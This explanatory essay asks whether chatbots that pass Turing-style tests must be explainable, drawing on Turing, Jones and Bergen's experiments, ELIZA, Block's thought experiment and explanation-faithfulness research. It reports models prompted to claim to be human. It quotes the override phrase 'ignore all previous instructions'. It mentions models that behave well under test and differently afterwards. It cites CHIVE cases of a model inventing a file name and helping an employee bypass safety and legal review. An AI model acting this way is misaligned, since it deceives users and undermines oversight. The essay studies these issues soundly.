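# Must conversational AI that passes for human be explainable?

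## What do "passing for human" and "explainable" mean?

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. Current chatbots run on large language models, which are neural networks trained on enormous quantities of text. Some can now pass for human, meaning that people cannot reliably tell them from a person in a typed conversation. A system is explainable when the people who need to know why it produced a given output can get an adequate answer. Whether a chatbot that passes for human must also be explainable depends a good deal on how one defines "passes for human", "explainable" and "must".

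### Turing's imitation game

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing machines by their conversation in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to discuss and replaced it with a game. In the first version, a man and a woman answer questions from an interrogator in a separate room, who knows them only as X and Y and must decide which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Their answers are typewritten so that their voices don't give them away. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Later in the paper, a man takes the woman's part, and the interrogator has to tell a machine from a human, as in the familiar version of the test.

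Turing called the players "witnesses". They may boast as much as they like about their charms or their strength, but the interrogator cannot demand a demonstration and must judge them by their text alone. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questions. Guessing gives 50 per cent, so he was predicting frequent mistakes rather than a perfect disguise. Researchers have since varied the rules a good deal. In the broad sense, an imitation test is any test that a machine passes when judges cannot reliably tell its conversation from a human's.

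The rules of Turing's game don't require the machine to be honest. One of his sample questions asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and the answer, given after a pause of about thirty seconds, is 105621 instead of the correct 105721. Turing later explained that a machine programmed for the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, because its accuracy would otherwise give it away. The rules also don't require anyone to understand the machine. Turing wanted to allow a machine "whose manner of operation cannot be satisfactorily described by its constructors".

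### How a chatbot produces a reply

Turing estimated that sixty programmers, working steadily for fifty years and throwing nothing away, might write a program for the imitation game by hand. He preferred to build a simple machine and teach it. Chatbots are made in a way much closer to his second plan. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed scientific review, describes the stages of training.

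Developers begin with a neural network, a large set of simple calculating units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and a large model has hundreds of billions of weights. In pre-training, developers run vast amounts of text through the network. At each point, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. When the prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the right token more likely. After billions or trillions of examples, the result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but has no particular tendency to be helpful. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on chosen examples, then rewarding the replies that people prefer and penalising the others. For mathematics and computer code, they can reward answers that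 are verified as correct.

A company then builds a product around the model, with a chat window, filters and perhaps access to the web. This company may not be the one that trained the model. A shop, for example, can build its customer-service assistant on another firm's system. It does this largely through a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. The system prompt may include a persona prompt, an instruction to speak as a particular kind of person, such as a cheerful sales assistant in her twenties.

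When a user sends a message, the software joins the system prompt, the conversation so far and the new message into one long text. The model computes probabilities for the next token, the software picks one (often with an element of chance), adds it to the end and runs the model again. This goes on until the model produces a marker that ends the reply. If *c* stands for everything in the text before the reply, and *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on for the tokens of the reply, then

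P(reply | *c*) = P(*r*₁ | *c*) × P(*r*₂ | *c*, *r*₁) × P(*r*₃ | *c*, *r*₁, *r*₂) × …

Many recent models work through a problem in writing before answering it. This written reasoning, also known as a chain of thought, becomes part of the text from which the model generates its answer.

Nobody writes down the rule by which the model picks its words. The developers write the training procedure and choose the data, and training produces the weights. "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn," Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks. Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, says in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that the strategies a model learns in training "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers". Turing expected that the teacher of a learning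 machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to some extent to predict what the pupil would do.

### Three questions inside "transparency"

Suppose a customer asks an online shop's chatbot whether she can return a kettle she bought five weeks ago. The chatbot says she cannot, because the return period is thirty days. A line above the chat window reads "You are talking to an AI assistant".

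The customer can learn from that line whether she is talking to a machine, but not why it gave this reply. The shop may have written a thirty-day limit into the system prompt. Or the system prompt may contain nothing about returns, and the figure may come from the thousands of other shops' policies in the training text, in which case the customer may have been denied a right she has. A general account of how language models work, such as the one above, doesn't help her tell which happened, because it is consistent with both. Conversely, the shop could show her the exact sentence in its policy that led to the reply, and she would still not know whether a clerk or a program had typed the reply.

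People use the word "transparency" for all of this. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, acknowledges in its AI principle *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)* that the term "carries multiple meanings", and it asks for several of them. Those who build and run AI systems should make people aware that they are dealing with one, foster a general understanding of such systems, and give those affected by an output information about the factors or logic that led to it. Only the last request has the condition "where feasible and useful". A firm can therefore meet the first two requests and call itself transparent without explaining to a customer why its system gave a particular answer.

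Disclosure, which answers her first question, means telling people that they are talking to a machine, but not how or why it answers as it does. An explanation answers a person's question about why a system produced a given reply. Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand the internal processes that produce a system's output in general. Among other things, interpretability researchers look for features, which are patterns of activity inside a network that represent something a person can name.

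### Explanations, faithful and plausible

There is no generally accepted definition of explanation. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares several and combines them into one, in which an explanation is information that contributes to someone's understanding of a matter, in a given context and for a given goal. That "someone" is a typical member of a group, with the group's background knowledge. In the paper's example, the owner, repairer and programmer of a smart coffee machine would each need a different explanation. ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, also distinguish between audiences. The contents of their technical specification *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025) list separate objectives for users, developers, auditors, regulators and "AI subjects", among others.

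Explainability is always relative to an audience. A system is explainable when the people who need adequate explanations of it can get them, whether from the system itself or from another source. Leue and colleagues distinguish the explaining system from the explained one, as when a phone app tells the owner why the coffee machine failed. An explanation of a chatbot might come from the shop's staff or from a researcher's instrument. A self-explanation is an account of its own reply that the language model writes in ordinary language.

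Usage is looser than these definitions suggest. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably. But they insist on distinguishing plausible explanations from faithful ones, which matters more for chatbots. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it reports what caused the output. If the customer asks why she cannot return the kettle, and the chatbot answers that shop policy sets a thirty-day limit, she will probably believe it. The explanation is faithful only if such a policy did lead to the reply. If the number came from other shops' policies in the training text, the explanation is just as plausible but unfaithful.

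Jacovi and Goldberg think it is dangerous to confuse a convincing explanation with a faithful one. They imagine a judge who reads a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the judge assumes that the explanation gives the program's real reasons, a convincing but unfaithful one may do more harm than any other kind. Readers cannot detect the problem by reading more carefully, because anyone who understood the model well enough to check the explanation would not have needed it. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that a strictly faithful explanation exists, because every explanation simplifies the computation. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which inputs. That standard seems sensible, and it still rules out the invented policy.

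Language models make the confusion easier because fluent reasons are the sort of text they produce. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), an analysis drawing on policing, warns of "a compelling illusion of explainability", in which the output reads like an explanation and officials who rely on explanations for oversight may accept it as one.

### Measuring whether an explanation helps

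In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) treats usefulness as a third quality of explanations, beside faithfulness and plausibility. One way to measure it is simulatability, which is how well a person who has an explanation can predict what the system will do on other inputs. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, measured how well people predicted a model's behaviour before and after seeing explanations. For example, if a reader correctly guesses 60 of a chatbot's answers to 100 new yes-or-no questions unaided, and 75 with explanations of its earlier answers, the explanations have improved her accuracy by 15 percentage points.

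Real gains can be much smaller. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 volunteers a question, the answer from GPT-4 (an OpenAI model from 2023) and a changed version of the question. For example, "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" might become a question about a sports car. The volunteers had to predict GPT-4's answer to the new version, even if they disagreed with it. They were right 61.4 per cent of the time without GPT-4's explanation of its first answer and 63.4 per cent with it, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. With so few people, the two-point gain in accuracy could easily be chance, and it does little to justify the much larger rise in confidence.

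Researchers disagree about what such a score measures. Hong and Roth follow earlier work in treating simulatability as a special case of faithfulness, while *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes it as a shift away from faithfulness and towards usefulness for the reader. The second description seems safer. A customer told that "the policy is thirty days" could correctly predict the chatbot's answers about toasters and lamps even if no such policy existed, while a faithful explanation consisting of a million numbers would not help her predict anything.

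### What "must" could mean

Someone who says a chatbot must be explainable may be making a claim about intelligence, that a thing which cannot give reasons does not really understand. Turing came close to this when he compared his game to an oral examination, which shows whether a candidate understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion". His imaginary examiner asks a sonnet-writing machine why it compared someone to a summer's day when a spring day would have done as well, and the machine answers that "a spring day" would not scan. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) includes a similar demand in its theory, which treats the ability to justify answers as an extension of the ability to give them. The justification it requires is about the subject matter, such as the metre of the line, and not the machinery, on the grounds that people cannot report what their neurons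 did either. A chatbot could therefore meet this demand by giving correct reasons about sonnets that don't accurately describe how it chose the words.

"Must" can also express a duty. Here the claim is that people are owed an explanation, whether or not the machine understands anything, because without one they cannot contest how it has treated them. The OECD gives this reason when it asks for information that lets people challenge an output. Where the law recognises this claim, lawyers call it a right to explanation, which entitles people to be told how an automated system contributed to a decision about them. The customer with the kettle needs the actual reason for the refusal, in words she can follow and dispute, rather than a clever justification of thirty-day limits in general.

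Engineers would need explanations even if no user ever asked for one. Barez and colleagues point out that the standard safety methods work on a model's behaviour, by rewarding good replies and searching for bad ones, and can miss a model that behaves well under test and differently afterwards. They hope that examining the model's internal mechanism would expose such a fault, but leave open whether present methods can do this. An engineer looking for such a fault needs a faithful explanation above all, even if no customer would understand it.

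## How does passing an imitation test differ from being understood?

The judge in an imitation test decides only which of two partners is human, and can guess correctly without knowing why the machine wrote what it wrote. People understand a machine when they can say why it gave a particular reply, or at least how it produces replies in general. Passing the test and being understood can each occur without the other. People understand every rule in ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, but it fails the test. Current language models pass it, although their own makers understand them only in part.

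### Jones and Bergen's experiment

The cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen ran the closest modern version of Turing's game, which they report in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). They released their first results in March 2025. They recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

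Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as human witness. The interrogator had up to five minutes to question a person and a machine on a split screen that looked like a messaging app. The software briefly delayed each of the machine's messages, depending on its length. The interrogator then said which one they thought was human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games.

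The models tested were GPT-4.5 from OpenAI and LLaMa-3.1-405B from Meta, with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and ELIZA as baselines. In some games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa had only a minimal prompt, which contained the rules of the Turing test they were in, some recent news, and an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. In other games, they also had a persona prompt, with instructions to write as a rather introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

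The table gives the percentage of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human.

| Machine | Students | Prolific | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| LLaMa with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| LLaMa without persona | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17 | 25 | 21 |

Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if its score is not significantly below 50 per cent, the rate expected from guessing. This criterion is slightly awkward because a small or careless experiment could fail to find a difference even if one exists. They rely on ELIZA's low score to show that the interrogators were not simply guessing, but it doesn't show that the experiment would have detected a small difference. LLaMa's 45 per cent among the students comes from 108 games and is compatible with a true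 rate between about 36 and 55 per cent. The result for GPT-4.5 is much firmer, because both groups chose it over the real person significantly more often than chance.

If interrogators pick GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time, they can tell it apart from a person but attach the wrong labels. Jones and Bergen answer that people also differ in how human they seem, so one person could beat another in the same way. They add that the human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

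### What the judges went by

Turing's sample questions were about arithmetic, chess and poetry. Jones and Bergen's interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent of games. They made small talk in 61 per cent, and in 50 per cent they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. The most common reasons for a verdict were the witness's writing style, such as a typo (27 per cent), and the flow of the conversation (23 per cent). Many interrogators reported only a feeling, including one who wrote, "I don't know why, it feels right."

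These habits did not work especially well. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least effective, perhaps because the training text contains many descriptions of experiences such as being in love. Interrogators did best when they typed nonsense or tried a standard trick for derailing a chatbot, such as "ignore all previous instructions". But few did so, and those few may have been better judges anyway. Verdicts were also more accurate when interrogators judged a witness to be human for not knowing something that any AI would know.

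Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human, or clashes with the interrogator's idea of a machine. If that is right, a machine can pass because its judges misunderstand it. A Finnish experiment from May 2026 caught this happening. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 to fail in Finnish, a language with much less training text than English and a wide gap between its written and spoken forms. Each judge put a question to a person and to the model, saw both answers side by side, and repeated this at least three times before giving a final verdict. Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were too unsure to count either way. The researchers' measure, which is zero when judges do no better than guessing, came out at

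(17 − 16) / (17 + 16 + 3) ≈ 0.03

With so few verdicts, the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.36. At the top of that range, judges would be right about two times in three. The judges' reasons are more informative than the total. In 23 exchanges, they explicitly took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. They were right in 2 of them, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6. They believed a machine couldn't write the way Finns talk, but it could, so they often mistook it for the human. Earlier Finnish studies, in which people imitated members of other social groups, had found language to be the most reliable clue.

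### The difference a prompt makes

The persona prompt raised GPT-4.5's score from 36 to 73 per cent without changing the network's weights. Without the prompt, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group.

Jones and Bergen do not think that relying on a persona prompt undermines the pass. Every program needs instructions, and a language model with none would fail by admitting to being an AI. Developers could also train the persona into the weights, making the prompt unnecessary. This seems a fair defence of the result as evidence of imitation. But a pass has little to do with whether anyone understands the machine, since whatever researchers knew about the inside of GPT-4.5 was equally true in the games it won with the prompt and those it lost without it.

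An interrogator who had read the prompt would know why the witness used slang and seemed shy, but not why it named one favourite band rather than another. A customer using a shop's chat window would not normally see the prompt at all.

In *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, UC San Diego's announcement of the study, Bergen said that the models can appear human but may lack "the ability to figure out what it would take to appear human-like". The Finnish experiment suggests that models no longer lack this ability. Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to the model and asked it to suggest a prompt. It proposed the persona of a Finnish student or employee aged 18 to 35 who types quickly on a phone, forgets details, sometimes answers evasively and avoids "continual friendly validation". The researchers added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer, which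 they acknowledge may have helped.

The model's prompt also instructed it to say it was human if anyone asked. A machine in this game would give itself away by explaining itself truthfully. If the judge asks why it can't remember the name of its first teacher, a faithful answer might be that its instructions allow it to forget things, but it would do better to say that it was a long time ago. Because the rules reward plausible explanations over faithful ones, a good score is no reason to trust what a machine says about its own replies.

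### Longer talks, voices and particular people

Extending the conversations from five minutes to fifteen seems to have helped interrogators against the simple program ELIZA but not against language models. Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 new participants from Prolific, who had to talk for the full fifteen minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used its successor GPT-5 with the same persona prompt. Interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human in 59 per cent of games and LLaMa in 56 per cent. They picked ELIZA in 17 per cent, against 27 per cent in the five-minute games on Prolific. The Finnish games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, though most had only about five questions. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), in which people tried to recognise genuine online group discussions among generated ones, also found no significant effect of length, and its participants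 were close to guessing at sixteen posts.

Judges with special knowledge may be better at telling a machine from a person. Segersven and Henttonen cite an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a language model produced the right slang and facts but could not write convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Knowing about AI in general did not help Jones and Bergen's interrogators. However, none of those interrogators were professional experts, and Jones and Bergen gave them no practice and no reward for being right.

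Speech is harder to imitate than typing, or at least it was in 2025. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded 28 people in short conversations with nine systems that take in speech and answer in speech. They then asked 397 listeners to judge recordings. The listeners took each system for human between 7 and 31 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for real people speaking English and 70 per cent for real people speaking Chinese. Raters put the systems' memory and logic close to the human level, so content was not the main problem. The systems were recognisable by their regular rhythm, weak stress on important words and lack of "um"s and breaths. The listeners heard recordings of less than a minute or so and could not ask questions, which makes this a different task from Turing's. Newer systems may do better, but the study is still useful because a typed conversation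 hides these faults.

Imitating a particular person is harder than imitating people in general, at least when the judges know that person. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) calls this the Personal Imitation Game. An interrogator chats with a friend and with someone pretending to be that friend. The first trial had thirty people, in groups of three who knew each other well. The interrogators found the real friend in 17 of 30 rounds, which is indistinguishable from guessing, so even this human baseline is unreliable.

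The researchers then built a system to impersonate their lead author. It ran on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and drew on an archive of 434,085 messages from ten years of his conversations. For each reply, a search program found the 50 archive passages most similar to the current chat and added them to the prompt, along with his personality scores, notes on his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. Twenty of his friends took part without knowing a machine was involved. When the system competed with a friend pretending to be him, interrogators picked the system in 7 of 10 rounds. When it competed with him, they picked him in 13 of 20. Neither result is distinguishable from chance, so the experiment does not show that the system beats his friends or loses to him. When asked afterwards, 6 of the 20 friends said they had suspected an AI.

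The system's mistakes are more directly relevant to explanation. It exaggerated the man's style, using too many emojis and saying "let's gooooo" long before he would have. It repeated itself, although the prompt forbade repeated messages. It didn't push back when an interrogator called it incompetent, as the real man would have. Wellyanto and colleagues had written the instructions and knew exactly what material went in, but they could not say whether the model or their instruction to stay on topic caused the lack of pushback.

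### A program that anyone can explain

Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA, in its best-known version, imitates a psychiatrist. The philosopher Ned Block describes how it works in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). ELIZA looks for ranked keywords in what the user types. If someone types "My father is afraid of everybody", it finds both "father" and "everybody". Because "father" ranks higher, it gives one of its stored "father" replies, such as "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?"

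Other replies reuse the user's own words. Weizenbaum's program takes a sentence apart with what he called decomposition rules and builds the answer with what he called reassembly rules. It produces a reply to "You don't agree with me" roughly as follows.

1. The program scans the sentence and finds the keyword "you".
2. A decomposition rule splits the sentence into "you" and everything after it, "don't agree with me".
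3. The program swaps the pronouns, so that "you" becomes "I" and "me" becomes "you". The pieces are now "I" and "don't agree with you".
4. A reassembly rule puts the pieces into a fixed frame that begins "Why do you think that". The result is "Why do you think that I don't agree with you?"

This fully explains why ELIZA gave that reply. The explanation is faithful because it describes the steps the program carries out, and it lets a reader predict ELIZA's replies to other sentences. If the user types "You never listen to me", this rule produces "Why do you think that I never listen to you?" If the user types "You glorp with me", it produces "Why do you think that I glorp with you?" The second example shows that the rule does not depend on what the words mean. When there is no keyword, ELIZA uses something the user said earlier or a stock line such as "Who is the psychiatrist here, you or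 me?"

ELIZA still fooled people, at least briefly. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, some interrogators chose ELIZA as the human because it did not behave as they expected an AI to. "I don't think AI would be so rude," one said. With a list of its rules, they would have recognised it almost at once. ELIZA's occasional successes therefore depend on people not having an explanation of how it works, though one has existed for sixty years.

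### Block's machine

Block took ELIZA as a warning that people are gullible judges, so whether a machine thinks can hardly depend on whether it convinces them. He therefore considered an improved definition that needs no judge, under which a machine has conversational intelligence if it has the capacity to give a sensible sequence of replies to any sequence of remarks. He then described a machine that meets this definition but, in his view, has no intelligence at all.

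The number of different hour-long conversations that two people could type is enormous but finite, because there are only so many words and so much time. In a thought experiment, a very large team of programmers goes through all of these conversations and keeps those in which the second speaker's replies make sense. To make the replies convincing, the programmers might model them on a specific person, such as Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha. They record the selected conversations on tape.

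The interrogator types a sentence, A. The machine searches its tape for recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator types C, the machine looks for conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of those. It continues like this for an hour. Its replies will be as good as the programmers', whatever the interrogator says, yet Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun and put it on the tape.

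Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it is produced, a view he called psychologism. This view rules out only certain ways of producing the behaviour, so Martians who thought by quite different mechanisms could be as intelligent as people. His example of a way it rules out is a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man looks like a genius to anyone who doesn't know how he does it.

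Block argued that a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have an intelligence of its own, in reply to the objection that any machine's intelligence comes from its programmers. He compared such a machine to children, who do not owe their intelligence to their parents in the relevant sense. His verdict on the tape machine therefore does not apply to language models, since nobody wrote their replies in advance.

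The more serious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block put the number of meaningful twenty-word sentences at 10¹⁵, a figure he admitted was arbitrary, and assumed that an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them. This gives

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

possible conversations, while the observable universe contains something like 10⁸⁰ particles. Block also described a more economical version that stores the conversations as a branching tree, with one reply to each possible remark. If fifty of the hundred sentences are the interrogator's, the tree still has 10⁷⁵⁰ branches. Even four remarks from an interrogator, about as many as a witness received in a typical five-minute game of Jones and Bergen's, would require 10⁶⁰. The Earth has roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms.

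Block answered that the machine only had to be logically possible. A single conceivable counterexample refutes a definition of intelligence as the capacity for sensible conversation, just as a definition of life fails if it implies that paper clips are alive. Adding that the machine must not need impossibly large resources could repair the definition, but it would concede Block's point because it is a condition on how the machine works inside. He also suggested that if a machine only had to do as well as ordinary people, who get bored and misread things, a modest collection of stored conversations and some of ELIZA's tricks might be enough.

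In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007) grants that Block's machine is conceivable, and that passing the test therefore cannot logically guarantee intelligence. But he compares the test to an interactive proof in computer science, in which one party questions another until the chance that the other lacks the claimed ability is negligible, though never quite zero. Shieber argues that, under very weak assumptions about what can physically exist, a pass is statistical evidence of this kind that the machine has a general capacity for conversation and hasn't merely memorised its replies. He claims only that Block's argument fails to show that the test is insufficient for intelligence, not that he has shown it to be sufficient.

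Shieber's position seems more useful for machines that people have actually built. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion weights, far too few to hold a table of all conversations, so passing the test shows that it doesn't contain such a table. But this rules out only one mechanism, and doesn't show which of the countless others the model uses or explain why it gave a particular reply.

Block's machine shows that a machine could, in principle, converse at a human level and still be fully explainable, whether or not it is intelligent. Anyone could explain each of its replies completely by pointing to the place on the tape and, if necessary, to the programmer who wrote it. This is easy because somebody wrote down every reply. A machine small enough to build has to put together replies that nobody has stored, so an explanation has to account for the process that generates them.

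| System | Imitation test | Can people explain its replies? |
|---|---|---|
| ELIZA | Fails | Completely, from its rules |
| Block's machine (imaginary) | Would pass, up to the length of its recordings | Completely, from its tape |
| GPT-4.5 and LLaMa with a persona prompt | Pass | Only in part |
| GPT-4.5 and LLaMa without one | Fail with student judges | Only in part |

The neural networks behind modern conversational AI are only partly understood, though a good deal is known about them. Developers know the architecture, the training method and the prompt, and researchers have begun to find features inside the networks that people can name. But nobody can yet list the steps that produced a given reply, as they can for ELIZA.

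### When the makers cannot explain

Turing expected such ignorance in the teacher of a learning machine and contrasted it with ordinary computing, where the aim is to have a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment. His two ways of building a player for the imitation game would therefore fall in different rows of the table. If his sixty programmers had written a successful program by hand, they would have had at least some chance of explaining its replies, while the teacher of a learning machine might have had almost none. Turing regarded this ignorance as a consequence of learning, and his test did not require it.

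Half a century after Turing proposed his imitation game, Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001) objected in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* that the game encourages trickery, and that those who build programs for it know they are only trying to fool people. They named their alternative after Ada Lovelace, the nineteenth-century writer on Charles Babbage's planned computer, who held that machines should be credited with minds only when they originate something. Roughly, a machine passes the Lovelace Test if its human designer cannot explain how it produced its output. According to an article in Vice, the output must also not be a hardware fluke, and the machine must be able to reproduce the process that led to it.

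The requirement rules out the obvious cheats. ELIZA fails because Weizenbaum could explain everything his program said, and Block's machine fails for the same reason. But the result depends on what the designers happen to know, which is very odd. If a laboratory's model writes a story that nobody there can explain, it passes. If the researchers get better instruments a year later and trace the story to its origins in the network, the model fails, although the story and the weights haven't changed. Nobody concludes that a poet has no mind because a biographer has worked out where a poem came from. A laboratory could also improve its models' chances of passing by studying them less closely.

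A language model passes this test only if its designer cannot account for its output, so the result depends on what "account for" means. If a general description of training and token probabilities is enough, no language model can pass. If the designer has to explain why the model produced those particular words, almost any reply might pass, including a shop chatbot's refusal to take back a kettle. If the test correctly identifies minds, requiring chatbots to be explainable means requiring that they never pass it.

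Later proposals have dropped the requirement, and some ask the machine to give explanations instead of imitating anyone. In computer scientist Mark Riedl's Lovelace 2.0 test, a human evaluator chooses a kind of creative work and sets criteria for it, according to R&D World. A referee confirms that the task is possible, and the machine passes if its work meets the criteria, whether or not its designers can explain how it did the work.

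## What could an explanation of a chatbot's reply consist of?

People can explain a good deal about a chatbot's reply without looking inside the network. They can read the model's instructions and the documents it worked from, change its input and see how the reply changes, or trace a recurring behavior back to its training. Each of these methods answers a different question.

In an invented example, a customer tells a shop's chatbot, which the shop has named Emma, that the kettle she bought five weeks ago has stopped working and that she would like her money back. Emma replies, "I'm sorry, but we can't refund your kettle because our return period is thirty days." The customer asks why.

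Before Emma replied, the shop's software joined several texts together. The system prompt contained instructions for the model to call itself Emma, be warm and brief, and keep strictly to the shop's policy. A search program added two pages from the shop's website, the delivery page and the returns page, which gives the thirty-day limit. The customer's message followed. The shop also promises a refund for any faulty product within a year, but the search program missed the page with this guarantee because the customer had not used the word "faulty".

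### Instructions

The system prompt may explain why Emma made no exception for someone who was only five days late. These instructions are the easiest explanation to obtain because the shop has them on file, and its staff can rewrite a bad line the same day. The customer could also learn from them whether the shop had chosen to be strict. Some developers also publish general rules for their models, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, so that anyone can judge whether a reply was what the developer intended.

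An instruction explains a reply only if it made a difference. The shop can check this by deleting the line, generating the reply again many times and counting the refusals. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIVE, a system that automates this kind of check. CHIVE collects 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, most from real conversations. A second model looks for surprising behaviour, then runs 5 to 15 experiments, editing the prompt each time to see whether the behaviour becomes more or less frequent.

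Some of the causes were harmless-looking lines in a system prompt. One model made up a file name instead of reporting that the file was missing, because a rule required it to give "NO other text". Another helped an employee bypass safety review and legal oversight because of an instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold". These cases were hand-picked, but whoever wrote those lines could have reread them many times without suspecting the result.

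Published rules are even weaker explanations, because they describe how a developer wants a model to behave, which may not be how it behaves. Also, neither the Model Spec nor Emma's system prompt contains the number thirty.

### Sources

Many chatbots answer from documents that a search program has fetched, a method called retrieval-augmented generation, and cite those documents. If Emma's reply linked to the returns page, the customer would know where to check the claim. She might also notice that the page is about returning goods after a change of mind, which would give her grounds to dispute the reply.

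Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) argue in *Cited but Unused* that the usual check on a citation, whether the cited passage supports the claim, is not enough. They call a citation correct if the passage supports the claim, and faithful if the passage also influenced it. A model could give a correct but unfaithful citation by producing the thirty-day limit from its training and then linking to a page that happens to agree.

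The test is to change the fact in every retrieved passage and ask the question again. If the returns page is changed from thirty days to forty-five and Emma answers forty-five, the model used the page. If Emma still answers thirty, the number came from training. In six small open models, between 1.2 and 15.7 per cent of the claims that could be classified this way came from training. Within one family of models, the rate rose from 1.2 per cent in the smallest to 13.3 per cent in the largest. In the four models with at least 3 billion weights, 89 to 100 per cent of the claims that came from training still carried a citation, about the same as for claims that came from the passages. An automatic checker that judged whether the passages supported a claim did no better than chance at telling the two groups apart.

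The exact rates matter less than the pattern, because they depend on how large a change the researchers made. For one model, the rate was 4.6 per cent when they moved a date by two to five years and 16.3 per cent when they moved it by more than a century. In about a quarter of cases, the largest model in the family gave both the altered value and the one it had learned in training, with a note that the source seemed wrong. More capable models may do this more often, which would make the test harder to use on them.

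A faithful citation can still mislead the customer. Emma's stated reason may be exactly what led to the refusal, but it misstates the shop's policy on broken kettles. *Making Sense of the Unsensible* (Herrera, 2025) distinguishes truthfulness, meaning agreement with the facts or the source, from faithfulness. The citation also shows only what the search program found, so it omits the guarantee page, which matters most to this customer.

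### The parts of the input that mattered

An engineer at the shop might want to know which part of all this text produced the refusal. The simplest method is leave-one-out attribution, which Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define as the drop in the log-probability of the reply when one part of the context is removed. If *R* is the reply, *C* the full input and *s* the part in question, then

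score(*s*) = log P(*R* | *C*) − log P(*R* | *C* without *s*)

The software feeds the old reply to the model, rather than having it write a new one, and reads off the probability that the model would have given to each token. Logarithms are convenient because they turn the probability of a whole reply, which is a product of many small numbers, into a sum. A positive score means that the part made the reply more likely, and a negative score means that it made it less likely.

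Suppose the model gives Emma's exact words a probability of 0.02 when it has the full input. Without the returns page, the probability falls to 0.0004. Using natural logarithms, the page's score is

log 0.02 − log 0.0004 = −3.91 − (−7.82) = 3.91

which means that the page made the reply fifty times as likely. The other numbers in the table are also made up.

| Part removed | Probability of the same reply | Score |
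|---|---|---|
| Returns page | 0.0004 | 3.91 |
| "five weeks ago" | 0.002 | 2.30 |
| "Be warm and brief" | 0.010 | 0.69 |
| "Keep strictly to the policy" | 0.016 | 0.22 |
| Delivery page | 0.020 | 0 |

The engineer learns that the delivery page was irrelevant and the returns page mattered a great deal. But the instruction to be warm and brief, which has nothing to do with refunds, scores higher than the instruction to be strict. The score concerns Emma's exact words, including "I'm sorry", so a colder refusal counts as a different reply. An engineer who cares about the decision should measure the probability of any refusal instead. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, similarly judge a passage by whether it helps the model to answer correctly, not by its effect on the wording.

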